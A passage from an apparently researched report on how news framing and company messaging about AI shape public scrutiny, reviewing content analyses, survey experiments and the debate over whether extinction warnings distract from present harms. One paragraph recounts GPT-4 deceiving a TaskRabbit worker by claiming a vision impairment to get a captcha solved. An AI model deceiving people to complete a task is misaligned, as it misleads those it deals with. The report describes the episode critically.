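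Comparing two accidents can't isolate the effect of a frame. Three Mile Island was the longer and more confusing emergency, during which the governor advised pregnant women and small children nearby to leave. It also came after Vietnam and Watergate, when Americans trusted officials less. The accident and the rival frames also seem to have strengthened each other. In 1979 Time wrote that critics of nuclear power had been on the defensive for years because their complaints about safety "had lacked credibility". In Gamson and Modigliani's favor, public support for nuclear power had begun to fall before the accident.

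The amount of coverage may matter more than the frame. A writer quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994) held that public opposition to risky technologies "rises and falls with the volume of reporting". The same article criticised scare coverage for nearly paralysing the American nuclear industry over an accident that killed nobody. A rival frame can therefore bring more scrutiny than the harm deserves, though there can be too little scrutiny without one.

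For a rival frame to reach the news, somebody also has to be willing to argue for it at the time. When Wisconsin repealed its ban on new nuclear plants in 2016, the arguments against nuclear power had been familiar for decades. But the industry's public relations staff described the repeal as progress for the state, and journalists, who thought it a non-issue, reported little beyond the bill's passage. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that people who want AI regulation should influence the media environment before a serious accident happens, perhaps through realistic fiction.

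The Fermi case also shows a limit of content analysis. Coders can only classify published articles, so they will miss a company's framing when it works so well that editors see no story.

### Three newspapers before ChatGPT

*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, is the best-known early study of AI news. It described British coverage at the time as led by industry. Businesspeople were among the most cited sources, and articles that cited them tended to be more positive. Critics took this as a sign that the press was playing down the risks. But the study covers the British press before most readers had used a chatbot, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

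Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, collected all 208 articles with AI as a central topic that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between 1 July 2021 and 30 June 2022. Three trained graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whether it said more about AI's benefits or its drawbacks, what kinds of harm it mentioned and whom it cited. The coders agreed well with one another.

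Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the 208 articles and costs in 37 percent, while the rest were balanced or mentioned neither. The overall tilt toward benefits came from the Journal, a business newspaper. It published 100 of the articles, and 58 percent of those were mainly positive. In the other two papers combined, costs dominated in 46 percent of articles and benefits in 34 percent.

Very little of the companies' grandest language reached the news. Most articles contained neither hype, which Vicsek and colleagues define as extremely positive or grandiose expectations, nor talk of disappointment. Of the two, disappointment was clearly more common. Hype usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone in the industry who was working on the product. Comparisons of AI with electricity and fire appeared, but one article called IBM's Watson, once the company's showpiece AI system, a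 "sobering example" of hubris. Terms like "superintelligence" almost never appeared, and reporters who used them were mostly criticising them. On 29 June 2022 the Journal ran the headline "Tech giants pour billions into AI, but hype doesn't always match reality". OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later, and some of that disappointment now looks mistaken.

More than half of the 208 articles mentioned AI's technical shortcomings. About a quarter mentioned problems of power, regulation and oversight, and a similar share mentioned bias, marginalisation or inequality. A fifth mentioned surveillance or privacy. Only five mentioned mass job losses, although these had been a prominent fear in the 2010s. A few articles treated AI's slow progress as good news because it left jobs intact.

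The most common criticism was that the products didn't work as well as promised. This criticism leaves out people who lose work to products that do work.

Vicsek and colleagues then asked who the sources were. They counted a source as invested if the person had a stake in the AI product under discussion. This includes company executives and university researchers building the system, since the researchers want it to succeed and may be hoping for funding.

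| Who the article cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested sources and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only other sources, or none | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Four in five articles cited at least one invested source, and a quarter cited nobody else. Articles that cited only invested sources were almost four times as likely to say that the future would be better as articles that cited only people without a stake.

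### Why the pattern doesn't prove influence

The table doesn't show whether talking to people from the companies leads reporters to write more positive articles, because the numbers would look much the same if no company had ever changed a reporter's mind.

Suppose a newspaper runs two stories in a week, one about a hospital buying software that reads X-rays and the other about police arresting the wrong man because of a faulty face match. The first reporter calls the software company and the hospital, and the second calls the man and his lawyer. A researcher coding the articles will find a source with a stake in the technology only in the positive one, but the subject of each story determined both its tone and its sources.

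Differences between outlets could produce the same pattern. If the Journal covers more product launches than the Post, it will cite more executives and publish more positive articles, whatever those executives say. Reporters also choose sources to suit an angle they already have. Some of the 41 articles in the bottom row cited nobody, and those are more likely than the others to be opinion pieces.

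A better test would compare articles about the same event. When a company launches a product, several papers cover it on the same day, and some reporters call an outside expert while others don't. If the articles with an outside expert mention more harms, the subject can't be the reason, although more sceptical reporters may be more likely to make the call. A large newsroom could control for this at little expense by requiring an outside call for a random half of its launch stories and comparing how many harms each half mentions.

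Much depends on the reporter, who can listen to a company and still write a critical story, as reporters did at Three Mile Island. Among the articles Vicsek and colleagues studied that cited only invested sources, 38 percent of those in the Times were mainly about costs, compared with 7 percent in the Journal. When they read the critical articles closely, they found that the journalists had added their own objections.

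The table could also understate the companies' influence, because companies choose when to make announcements. If ten launches fill a technology desk's week, the reporter may cover every one sceptically, which would count as tough coverage, and still have no time to look into what drivers or warehouse workers earn.

The source counts are less open to other explanations than the correlation is. People who worked for a company or business appeared in 155 of the 208 articles, politicians and officials in 35, former company employees in 32, and activists in 8. Seven of the 8 articles with activists were mainly about costs, as were 63 percent of the articles with politicians or officials. Whether or not executives changed anyone's mind, readers of these papers heard from them far more often than from the people who usually raise objections.

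### The news after ChatGPT

These findings come from a year when AI coverage had dipped. According to Vicsek and colleagues, the number of AI articles in the three newspapers peaked in 2019, declined, and then rose sharply in 2023. The findings therefore can't show how newspapers cover AI during a boom, when revolutionary framing is strongest. Vicsek and colleagues also warn that the three newspapers may be more critical than others.

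Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute told Columbia Journalism Review that news of a new technology often starts with expectations and promises and then splits into two extremes. Early ChatGPT coverage fits this description. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) examined AI companies' websites, public statements by prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis describes four recurring themes: people presented chatbots as if they knew things, dwelt on their uncanny behaviour, treated the rivalry between companies as a battle, and spoke of AI as an apocalypse or a salvation.

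Some of this came from companies and their allies. Bill Gates announced on his blog that "The Age of AI has begun". But newspapers also supplied plenty themselves. Times journalist Kevin Roose published a long conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. Bareis also found that the Times used the battle metaphor more than the chief executives did. It ran an article headlined "Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever", while Google's head, Sundar Pichai, told a Times interviewer that he was sometimes concerned "when people use the word 'race'". Pichai had reasons to sound responsible, and Google was competing hard whatever he said, but in this case reporters still did more than pass on the companies' excitement.

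Bareis interprets 86 articles hand-picked from several hundred search results, with a focus on what chatbots could do, and doesn't count how many contain each theme. The study shows that these themes appeared in an influential newspaper and how they reinforced one another, but it can't show how common they were or whether the Times published less about wages or privacy because of them.

Studies with larger samples disagree about the balance of coverage after ChatGPT's launch. Vicsek and colleagues cite two that found more emphasis on risks than before and one that found positive coverage still dominant. Most of this research looked only at headlines or parts of articles because there were so many articles. Researchers at Bar-Ilan University, who studied news about ChatGPT from around the world, describe a mixture of wonder at promised advances in health care and education and worry about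 job losses and cheating. Articles about politics were much darker, depicting chatbots that manipulate elections and spread unstoppable disinformation.

The most detailed count concerns health. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 21,773 items about language models and health, dating from December 2022 to December 2024, from news outlets, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. They used a language model to classify much of the content. News had the least positive tone of the five sources, neutral on average, and TikTok and YouTube had the most positive. Discussion overall became more positive over the two years.

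About 79 percent of news items also mentioned problems with information quality, such as invented facts, bias or deepfakes, compared with 57 percent of press releases. Risks to individuals, such as lost work and excessive reliance on AI, appeared in 62 percent of news items. So claims about AI and health were more likely to come with a warning in news items than in press releases.

These warnings rarely came with much context or explanation. Only 31.5 percent of news items set their subject in a wider social context, while 75 percent focused on a particular case or event (an item could do both). The news mentioned the economy more often than any other channel did, in 42 percent of items, but mostly covered companies and the wider economy, whereas people on TikTok were more likely to talk about their own money. Fewer than 3 percent of news items explained that language models generate text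 instead of looking it up, which causes many of the chatbot errors that the news reported. A reader could learn from such coverage that a chatbot made a dangerous mistake without learning how common such mistakes are or who should prevent them.

The results also fit the idea that safety harms reach the news more easily than distributional harms because they leave clearer records. But Zhou and colleagues did not design their categories to test this, and a study of health news was likely to find more about safety anyway.

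### What readers took from it

To learn whether news coverage changed what people thought, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly and find out what they read. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) did this in the Netherlands. Scholars have long blamed the news media for moral panics, which are bursts of public alarm out of proportion to the threat, without much direct evidence.

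Dubèl and colleagues gathered 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT that Dutch news outlets published between January and October 2023. Software scored the tone of each sentence that named ChatGPT. Over the same months, a panel of Dutch adults answered several rounds of questions about whether they had heard of ChatGPT, how much it would affect society, and whether it would make society better or worse. About 1,200 people answered the first round and 750 answered all of them. The researchers estimated each person's exposure to the coverage from the outlets they said they read and what those outlets had published in the previous four weeks.

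The researchers found no clear panic. The amount of coverage rose at first and then declined, its overall tone stayed about the same, and the share of negative sentences fell. Over time, the public also expected ChatGPT to have a smaller effect on society and viewed that effect slightly more favourably.

News exposure made people more likely to hear of ChatGPT. Among those who hadn't yet heard of it, the predicted share who would learn about it by the next round was 45 percent for people with low exposure and 54 percent for people with high exposure. But people who read more negative coverage did not become more negative, and people whose newspapers made ChatGPT sound powerful did not expect it to have a larger effect. In the terms used earlier, this is evidence for agenda-setting and against framing. People learned from the news that ChatGPT existed and mattered enough to write about, but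 they formed their opinions some other way.

This result is evidence against the assumption that readers absorb a newspaper's view of a technology, whether excited or alarmed, but it doesn't show that framing never works. The measure of exposure is rough, because someone who reads a newspaper every day may skip every article about AI. If most Dutch outlets wrote about ChatGPT in a similar tone, the researchers also had little difference to detect. And a single question about better or worse doesn't separate one harm from another.

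Many people also saw the companies' framing directly rather than through the news. More than half of the Dutch panel had heard of ChatGPT by the January and February 2023 round, and by February it had 100 million users worldwide. Bareis shows that OpenAI greeted visitors to its site with the line "Ask me anything!", which presents the product as something that knows everything.

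## What experiments show about readers of optimistic claims

Dubèl and colleagues could only estimate what their Dutch panel had read, because panel members chose their own newspapers. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to read an optimistic text, a pessimistic one or none. The groups should then be alike in other respects, so a later difference between them probably comes from the text. Experiments are somewhat less realistic, though, since few people read a single article about AI and then fill in a questionnaire about it.

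Experiments give fairly good evidence that framing changes how people judge a technology, but only weak evidence that it makes them worry less about the technology's harms, at least when researchers measure worry by asking whether people want rules.

### How far framing usually moves people

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pools the results of 138 experiments on political framing. Frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but these effects were small in more realistic studies where people met competing frames. Effects on behaviour were negligible.

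Psychologists usually call an effect of about half a standard deviation medium and one of about a fifth small. With a medium effect, the average person who read the frame would have a more favourable attitude than about 69 percent of those who didn't. That figure would be about 58 percent with a small effect and 50 percent with no effect.

The small figure seems the better starting point for claims about AI, because readers rarely hear only from companies, as Zhou and colleagues' count of warnings in health news suggests.

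The finding on behaviour also matters because scrutiny depends partly on people complaining to regulators or writing to their representatives. If framing rarely changes what people do, a customer who has come to admire a company may still complain when it overcharges her.

### Whether praise changes beliefs about AI

An early test of claims about AI found almost no effect. In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). Some also read that, according to some people, AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Others read that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity, and another group read both sentences.

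Everyone then said whether they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI. People who had read neither sentence averaged 2.50, those who read the optimistic sentence 2.59, those who read the pessimistic one 2.41, and those who read both 2.55. Only the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic groups was statistically significant, and at 0.17 standard deviations it was small even for framing research.

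In a May 2024 survey of 3,165 Americans, researchers at Georgia State University gave one group a 426-word mock news story titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which promised better diagnoses, more efficient work, personalised teaching and safer streets through facial recognition. Another group read a pessimistic story of about the same length on the same topics, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

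The optimistic story made participants more positive about the effects of future AI. They rated its likely effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the five ratings. The average was 0.40 points higher among people who read the optimistic story than in the control group, and 0.80 points lower among those who read the pessimistic story.

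The average doesn't show whether people became less worried about jobs in particular, which this report's question depends on. The five ratings were closely related (their reliability score, Cronbach's alpha, was 0.92 out of a possible 1), and people who expected AI to be good for schools mostly expected it to be good for jobs too. We would expect this pattern if people were reporting a general liking for AI, as in the affect heuristic, rather than judging each effect separately.

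The design also has a flaw that probably exaggerates the effects. The researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but they couldn't apply this rule to the control group, which had no article. The two article groups therefore ended up with more patient readers than the control group, and patient readers may be easier to persuade with a 400-word article.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a similar experiment on a narrower subject with 2,142 Americans. The optimistic text described how AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by far more if governments also adopted energy efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The pessimistic text described how AI's own electricity use could rival that of whole countries. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment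 from −100 to +100.

The control group, which read no text, gave an average rating of 8.5, close to neutral. The optimistic text raised the rating by 20.5 points, about a third of a standard deviation judging from the standard errors in the paper, and the pessimistic text lowered it by 29.4. Readers moved only part of the way towards the text's position, although they clearly understood it. When the researchers asked what the text claimed about the environment, the optimistic groups rated its claim above +70 and the pessimistic groups below −70.

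### Whether praise lowers the demand for rules

A company that wants less oversight needs more than a favourable opinion, and here the optimistic texts did much less.

In the Georgia State experiment, people rated, again from 1 to 7, how important it was for the federal government to regulate the further development of AI. The researchers had predicted that the optimistic story would lower this rating, but they found no significant drop. The pessimistic story raised it by 0.21 points.

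The study found no significant fall among readers of the optimistic story, but it could easily have missed a drop of 0.1, which is half the size of the rise that the pessimistic story caused. The p-value reported for the pessimistic story (0.008) implies a standard error of about 0.08, and the optimistic group was almost as large as the pessimistic one.

Brodeur and colleagues asked participants whether AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation. Their abstract lists "lower support for regulation" among the effects of positive messages, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Support fell by 4.2 points on the 200-point scale, with a one-sided p-value of 0.069, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test counts only changes in the direction the researchers predicted, so it is more lenient than the ordinary two-sided test, which gives a p-value of 0.138.

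The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from a drop of about 10 points to a rise of about 1. The study had enough participants to detect an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, but the observed effect was less than a tenth. The text that cited a news article produced a somewhat larger fall (6.0 points) than the text that cited a scientific study (2.5 points), and the news article result is statistically significant when the researchers follow their registered analysis plan exactly. Both a small effect and no effect are plausible.

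The control group's support for stricter regulation averaged 41.7, so even if the 4.2-point reduction is real, people who had read the praise would still average about 37, and most of them would want the rules. An effect of this size might matter in a close referendum, but a legislator could hardly use it as an excuse to drop a popular bill.

People who think better of a technology may keep wanting rules for it partly because they judge the rules separately. An article on what AI can do for schools, for example, gives a reader no reason to think that the existing rules are adequate. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) statistically analyzed survey answers on AI and EU law and found that one of the best predictors of support for legal requirements was whether people thought current regulation went far enough. Among people who saw AI mainly as an opportunity, support for regulation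 still depended on what they thought of the policies. This is a correlation, but it fits the earlier example of people who love cars and want crash tests.

### Why warnings do more than promises

In both American experiments, the pessimistic text changed beliefs more than the optimistic one. In the Georgia State experiment, people who read the pessimistic text also agreed more strongly that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications (up 0.31 on the 7-point scale), and less strongly that science can overcome almost any problem. The optimistic story did not significantly change either answer.

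If this pattern holds generally, companies can't buy much tolerance with promises. Efendic and colleagues' replication pointed the same way.

Brodeur and colleagues' results are less clear-cut. The table gives the control group's average on some of their questions and the change after each text. All scales run from −100 to +100. An asterisk marks a change that is not significant at the 5 percent level in a two-sided test.

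| Question | Control average | Change after optimistic text | Change after pessimistic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | 32.8 | +1.8* | −10.5 |
| AI will be good for my own work | 31.4 | −2.3* | −5.7 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | 41.7 | −4.2* | +5.4* |
| Government should subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |
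| I will use AI chatbots more in the next six months | 25.9 | −0.6* | −9.3 |
| I am likely to buy a chatbot subscription | −47.3 | +8.0 | −4.1* |

Only the pessimistic text affected responses about humanity and future chatbot use. But the optimistic text had more than twice the effect of the pessimistic one on responses about subsidies. It also made people keener on AI-enabled fridges, thermostats and washing machines, while the pessimistic text had no significant effect on interest in them. The two texts had effects of nearly the same size, in opposite directions, on responses about regulation. The paper counts the pessimistic text's effect as significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test. The usual summary, that warnings raise demand for regulation while promises leave it unchanged, is therefore based mostly on the Georgia State experiment.

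Brodeur and colleagues offer a mundane explanation that is probably right for much of this: each text mostly affected answers to questions on its own topic. The optimistic text and the subsidy question were both about buildings. The pessimistic text was about AI in general, with ChatGPT and Google searches as examples, as were the questions about humanity and chatbots. The pessimistic text's comparison, "as much electricity as Ireland," is also more vivid and easier to remember than the optimistic text's 8 percent saving by 2050.

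The experiments can't separate two other explanations. People may give more weight to bad news, or they may have heard the good news before. By May 2024 Americans had heard eighteen months of promises about AI, and a control group already influenced by those promises will barely differ from a group that reads them once more. If so, an optimistic article has a small effect because earlier articles had already influenced people's views. A study in a population that has heard little about AI would help, but such populations are getting hard to find.

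Warnings don't reliably increase support for action either. In a study of 2,440 American adults, political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, a distributional harm, and varied the forecast date among 2026, 2030 and 2060. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), people who read any of these forecasts became more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but not more supportive of universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining.

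### When praise for one product helps another

People who read that AI could save energy in buildings became more willing to pay for a chatbot (last row of the table), even though a chatbot doesn't make buildings more efficient and adds to electricity demand. Brodeur and colleagues had not predicted an effect in either direction. They suggest that consumers group very different technologies together under the label "AI".

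If the public groups a tumour-detecting program and a companion chatbot for teenagers together as AI, the chatbot's maker can benefit from talking about tumour detection without saying anything false. This grouping also works against companies, since the pessimistic text about electricity lowered people's hopes for AI's effect on humanity as a whole.

But the spillover was limited. The optimistic text did not make people expect to use chatbots more, or expect AI to be better for their own lives or work. Non-subscribers who read it were still unlikely to subscribe, averaging about −39 on the scale. The researchers also tested many outcomes, so one or two significant results could be due to chance. To show that praise for one product protects the maker of another from scrutiny, researchers would need a second experiment in which people read praise for the first product and answer questions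 about the harms of the second.

People who had read either text rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, by 4 to 5 points on average. Brodeur and colleagues think many had not previously considered the energy costs and energy savings together. This result complicates the idea that good news makes people complacent, because readers who realize they know less than they thought may be more open to a critic's argument, although the experiment did not test whether they were.

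### Trust in the machine itself

Promises might also make people trust a product more, so that they check its output less and report fewer mistakes. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, tested part of this idea in Germany in August 2025. In their first experiment, 862 people read a news article about a study in which a chatbot had answered patients' questions better than doctors. One version stressed progress and the other risk.

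When the article described the chatbot as neither warm and empathetic nor precise and objective, readers of the progress version trusted the AI more, by 0.43 points on a 7-point scale. When the description was precise and objective, this gap shrank by 0.48 points, to slightly below zero. When it was warm and empathetic, the gap shrank by 0.40 points, to almost zero. Either description alone raised trust as much as the progress frame did, and combining the frame with a description raised it no further.

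There was no neutral article, so nobody can tell whether the progress version raised trust or the risk version lowered it. Given the American results, most of the difference may well have come from the risk version lowering trust.

In the second experiment, 868 people read about AI and labour shortages, framed as progress or as risk, and then talked to a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. This time the framing had no direct effect on trust, on how credible or useful people found the chatbot, or on whether they intended to use it. It had a small indirect effect on trust, about 0.05 points on the 7-point scale. People who read the progress version felt less fear than those who read the risk version, and less fear went with more trust. Hope did not contribute to the effects in either experiment.

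Using the product for a few minutes seems to have mattered more than what people had read about it. That would help people scrutinize harms they can see for themselves, such as wrong answers. It would do little to reveal lower wages in another town, which people can't learn about by chatting with the product.

Silva Luna and colleagues also checked whether people who knew AI better were harder to sway. They combined attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and frequency of use into one index. People with high scores were more positive about AI throughout, but the framing affected them about as much as it affected everyone else. Because the index includes attitudes to AI, it can't isolate the effect of knowledge.

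### What nobody has tested

All of these experiments have the usual weakness of studies of emphasis frames, since people who read the optimistic texts learned of benefits that the others did not. No published experiment appears to compare a text announcing a new era with one that gives the same facts without the announcement, which limits every inference from the results above.

The closest test of wording is about language that makes software sound human. LaCroix and colleagues suspected that words like "reasoning" mislead the public, but they had no survey evidence. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide some in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They edited seven to eight pages of published articles into two versions. In one, nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms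 behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. Of the 815 people in the final sample, 718 read one of these edited packets, on either language models or recommendation systems.

The wording did not substantially change whom people held responsible for harms, whether they feared losing control of AI, whether they expected AI to replace human workers, or how well they thought safety testing works. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. This let them report evidence that the effect is absent or small, whereas a conventional test could only have failed to find an effect.

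The other 97 people read unedited articles on the dangers of AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons, and their views did shift substantially. So one reading session can change opinions about AI, but replacing the human-sounding words with plainer ones wasn't enough. Hou and colleagues don't rule out that the words affect people who hear them every day for years.

This result doesn't test revolutionary framing, because both versions were fairly excited about the technology. Even the plain one kept "today's AI boom" and the models' "runaway success". Menon and Zhang's experiment comes closer to such a test, since it used the phrase "transformative AI" and varied the urgency. Generally, people told that the upheaval would come in 2026 were no more concerned about job losses than people told 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news item about the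 study, mentions slightly more anxiety with shorter timelines, but also reports that support for government responses hardly changed. Revolutionary framing often includes urgency, which on this evidence adds little. However, the experiment's forecast was about a harm, while companies that promise a new era usually talk about its benefits.

Even the direction of the missing result is hard to guess. A new-era claim could act like the optimistic texts and raise hopes with little effect on the demand for rules. It could also frighten people, since it describes something unfamiliar and unavoidable, and then act more like the warnings. Or, as the weighting model predicts, people could still believe in a harm but treat it as trivial beside the scale of the change. The existing experiments would miss this last effect because they asked what people believed and supported, not how much each consideration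 mattered to them.

The experiments also did not use texts from companies selling the product. Brodeur and colleagues attributed their texts to a scientific study or a news article and found almost no difference between the two, while the Georgia State and German texts looked like news. Readers might trust a chief executive's promise less than a journalist's, or they might assume the executive knows what is coming.

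A better experiment would start by giving everyone the same short report of a harm, for example that drivers on a new app earn less per hour than they did two years ago. Half would then read a reply from the company that gives facts about its service, and the other half would read the same reply with an added claim that a new era of transport has begun. The researchers would ask how serious the drivers' loss is, whether officials should look into it, and how much it matters compared with the benefits, then ask again a month later. With as many people as Brodeur and colleagues had, split evenly between the two replies, the experiment could detect a fall in concern of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Detecting a fall as small as the one they found in support for regulation would take about twice as many people.

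## Whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms

Some of the chief executives who promise a new era also warn that AI could end humanity. Critics count these warnings as revolutionary framing too, because an executive who says a product could do this is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful and valuable. Many of the same critics add that the warnings draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, a claim called the distraction hypothesis. Researchers have tested it more directly than most claims about how companies frame AI.

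### How the charge developed

In 2021, Vinsel introduced the word "criti-hype" to complain about critics who repeated companies' exaggerations as warnings. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI products that attempt impossible tasks, gives an example of how this can mislead regulators. It counts emotion recognition among these tasks because people don't express emotions uniformly enough for software to read them. Senator Jeff Merkley, however, feared that governments would use the software to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. A law based on that fear might stop the police from using it at protests, but job applicants whom it misjudges would remain unprotected, and its manufacturers could quote a senator as evidence that it works well.

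In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI company leaders Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, along with hundreds of others, among them the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

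Within a day or so, a reply appeared on the website of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that industry leaders who believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. In June the editors of Nature compared talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price, *Big bang, low bar*, 2024).

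Alex Hanna, a researcher on AI and labour, and the linguist Emily Bender were blunter in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed as harms wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and software that helps employers underpay workers. They complained that the voluntary commitments AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023 hinted at an apocalypse instead of addressing harms like these.

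By 2026 critics had many more warnings to cite. In *At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt*, Kherroubi Garcia (2026) argues that AI companies spread fear about their own products so that people will trust only the maker to control them. He traces this use of fear to IBM salespeople who sowed doubt about a rival's computers in the 1970s. The examples range from OpenAI's refusal to release its full GPT-2 model in 2019 to Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Bender told the BBC that the companies are "saying 'look over here'" while environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers continue, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

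Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives the most concrete example. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's testing and failures, described how the model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a captcha by pretending to have a vision impairment. OpenAI left out that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account, a false name and a credit card, and prompted it when it lost track of the task. The historian Yuval Noah Harari then repeated the story on television and in The New York Times. The episode is little evidence of how dangerous later models are, but it shows a company's dramatic account reaching a large audience without the details people needed to judge it.

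Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, describe an inverted moral panic. They argue that the executives who sell AI are leading the alarm while asking for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules, whereas in an ordinary moral panic, politicians and newspapers denounce a group of outsiders.

### How a sincere warning could distract

These critics often accuse executives of bad faith, which is hard to prove, but their argument doesn't depend on it. Blake Richards and colleagues argue in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about how to use it. Suppose a legislative committee can hold six hearings on AI in a year. If the most famous people in the field all sincerely testify about extinction, the committee may spend four hearings on it, and illustrators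 whose work companies used without payment may not get one.

Companies might also prefer the rules that warnings of catastrophe lead to. According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), existential risk lets a company appear to call for regulation while avoiding rules for "lesser" technologies, and well-meaning academics can unintentionally help. A rule about a future superintelligence places little burden on a company today, whereas a rule about copyright or surveillance would apply to products already on sale.

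In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument from press articles and find most of it unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of extinction does. Technology executives have a lot of influence on policy debates, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. OpenAI whistleblowers also alleged in 2024 that the company's agreements stopped employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which would make little sense if the company wanted to advertise its dangers.

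The point about ChatGPT is convincing, but the one about OpenAI's agreements is weaker, because a company might welcome vague warnings from its chief executive but dislike specific ones from its engineers. One of the paper's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he isn't a neutral judge of the argument.

### The reply that the warnings may be true

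AI companies and safety researchers answer that their warnings are sincere and may be right. Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

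Many people who don't sell AI products also worry about catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that many experts independent of industry signed the 2023 statement. But Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "our survey suggests not", based on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers. The two surveys may not conflict, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about disinformation.

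Price, a philosopher, argues that even a small chance of catastrophe should be taken seriously, because the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. The median researcher's estimate of 5 percent is 500,000 times higher.

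This is a good reason not to dismiss a warning just because the speaker profits from it, as Nature's editors came close to doing. But a true warning can still distract from present harms, since it takes up as much of a committee's time as a false one.

Some versions of the claim that warnings are marketing are also impossible to test. Kherroubi Garcia thinks people should regard the companies' talk of danger only as a way to manufacture trust. If companies' promises, their warnings and their 2026 calls for a slower pace are all marketing, nothing a company says could count against the theory. The fast.ai reply at least proposed testing whether executives would shut down their data centres. But an executive who sincerely believed the warnings could still keep the data centres running if they expected rivals to carry on.

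A sincere warning can still be revolutionary framing. The 2023 statement named no product, no mechanism and nobody responsible for prevention, so it was revolutionary framing even if every signer was right. Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos Preview was more useful to regulators because it concerned a specific model and a specific danger, cyberattacks.

### Three experiments with headlines

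The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

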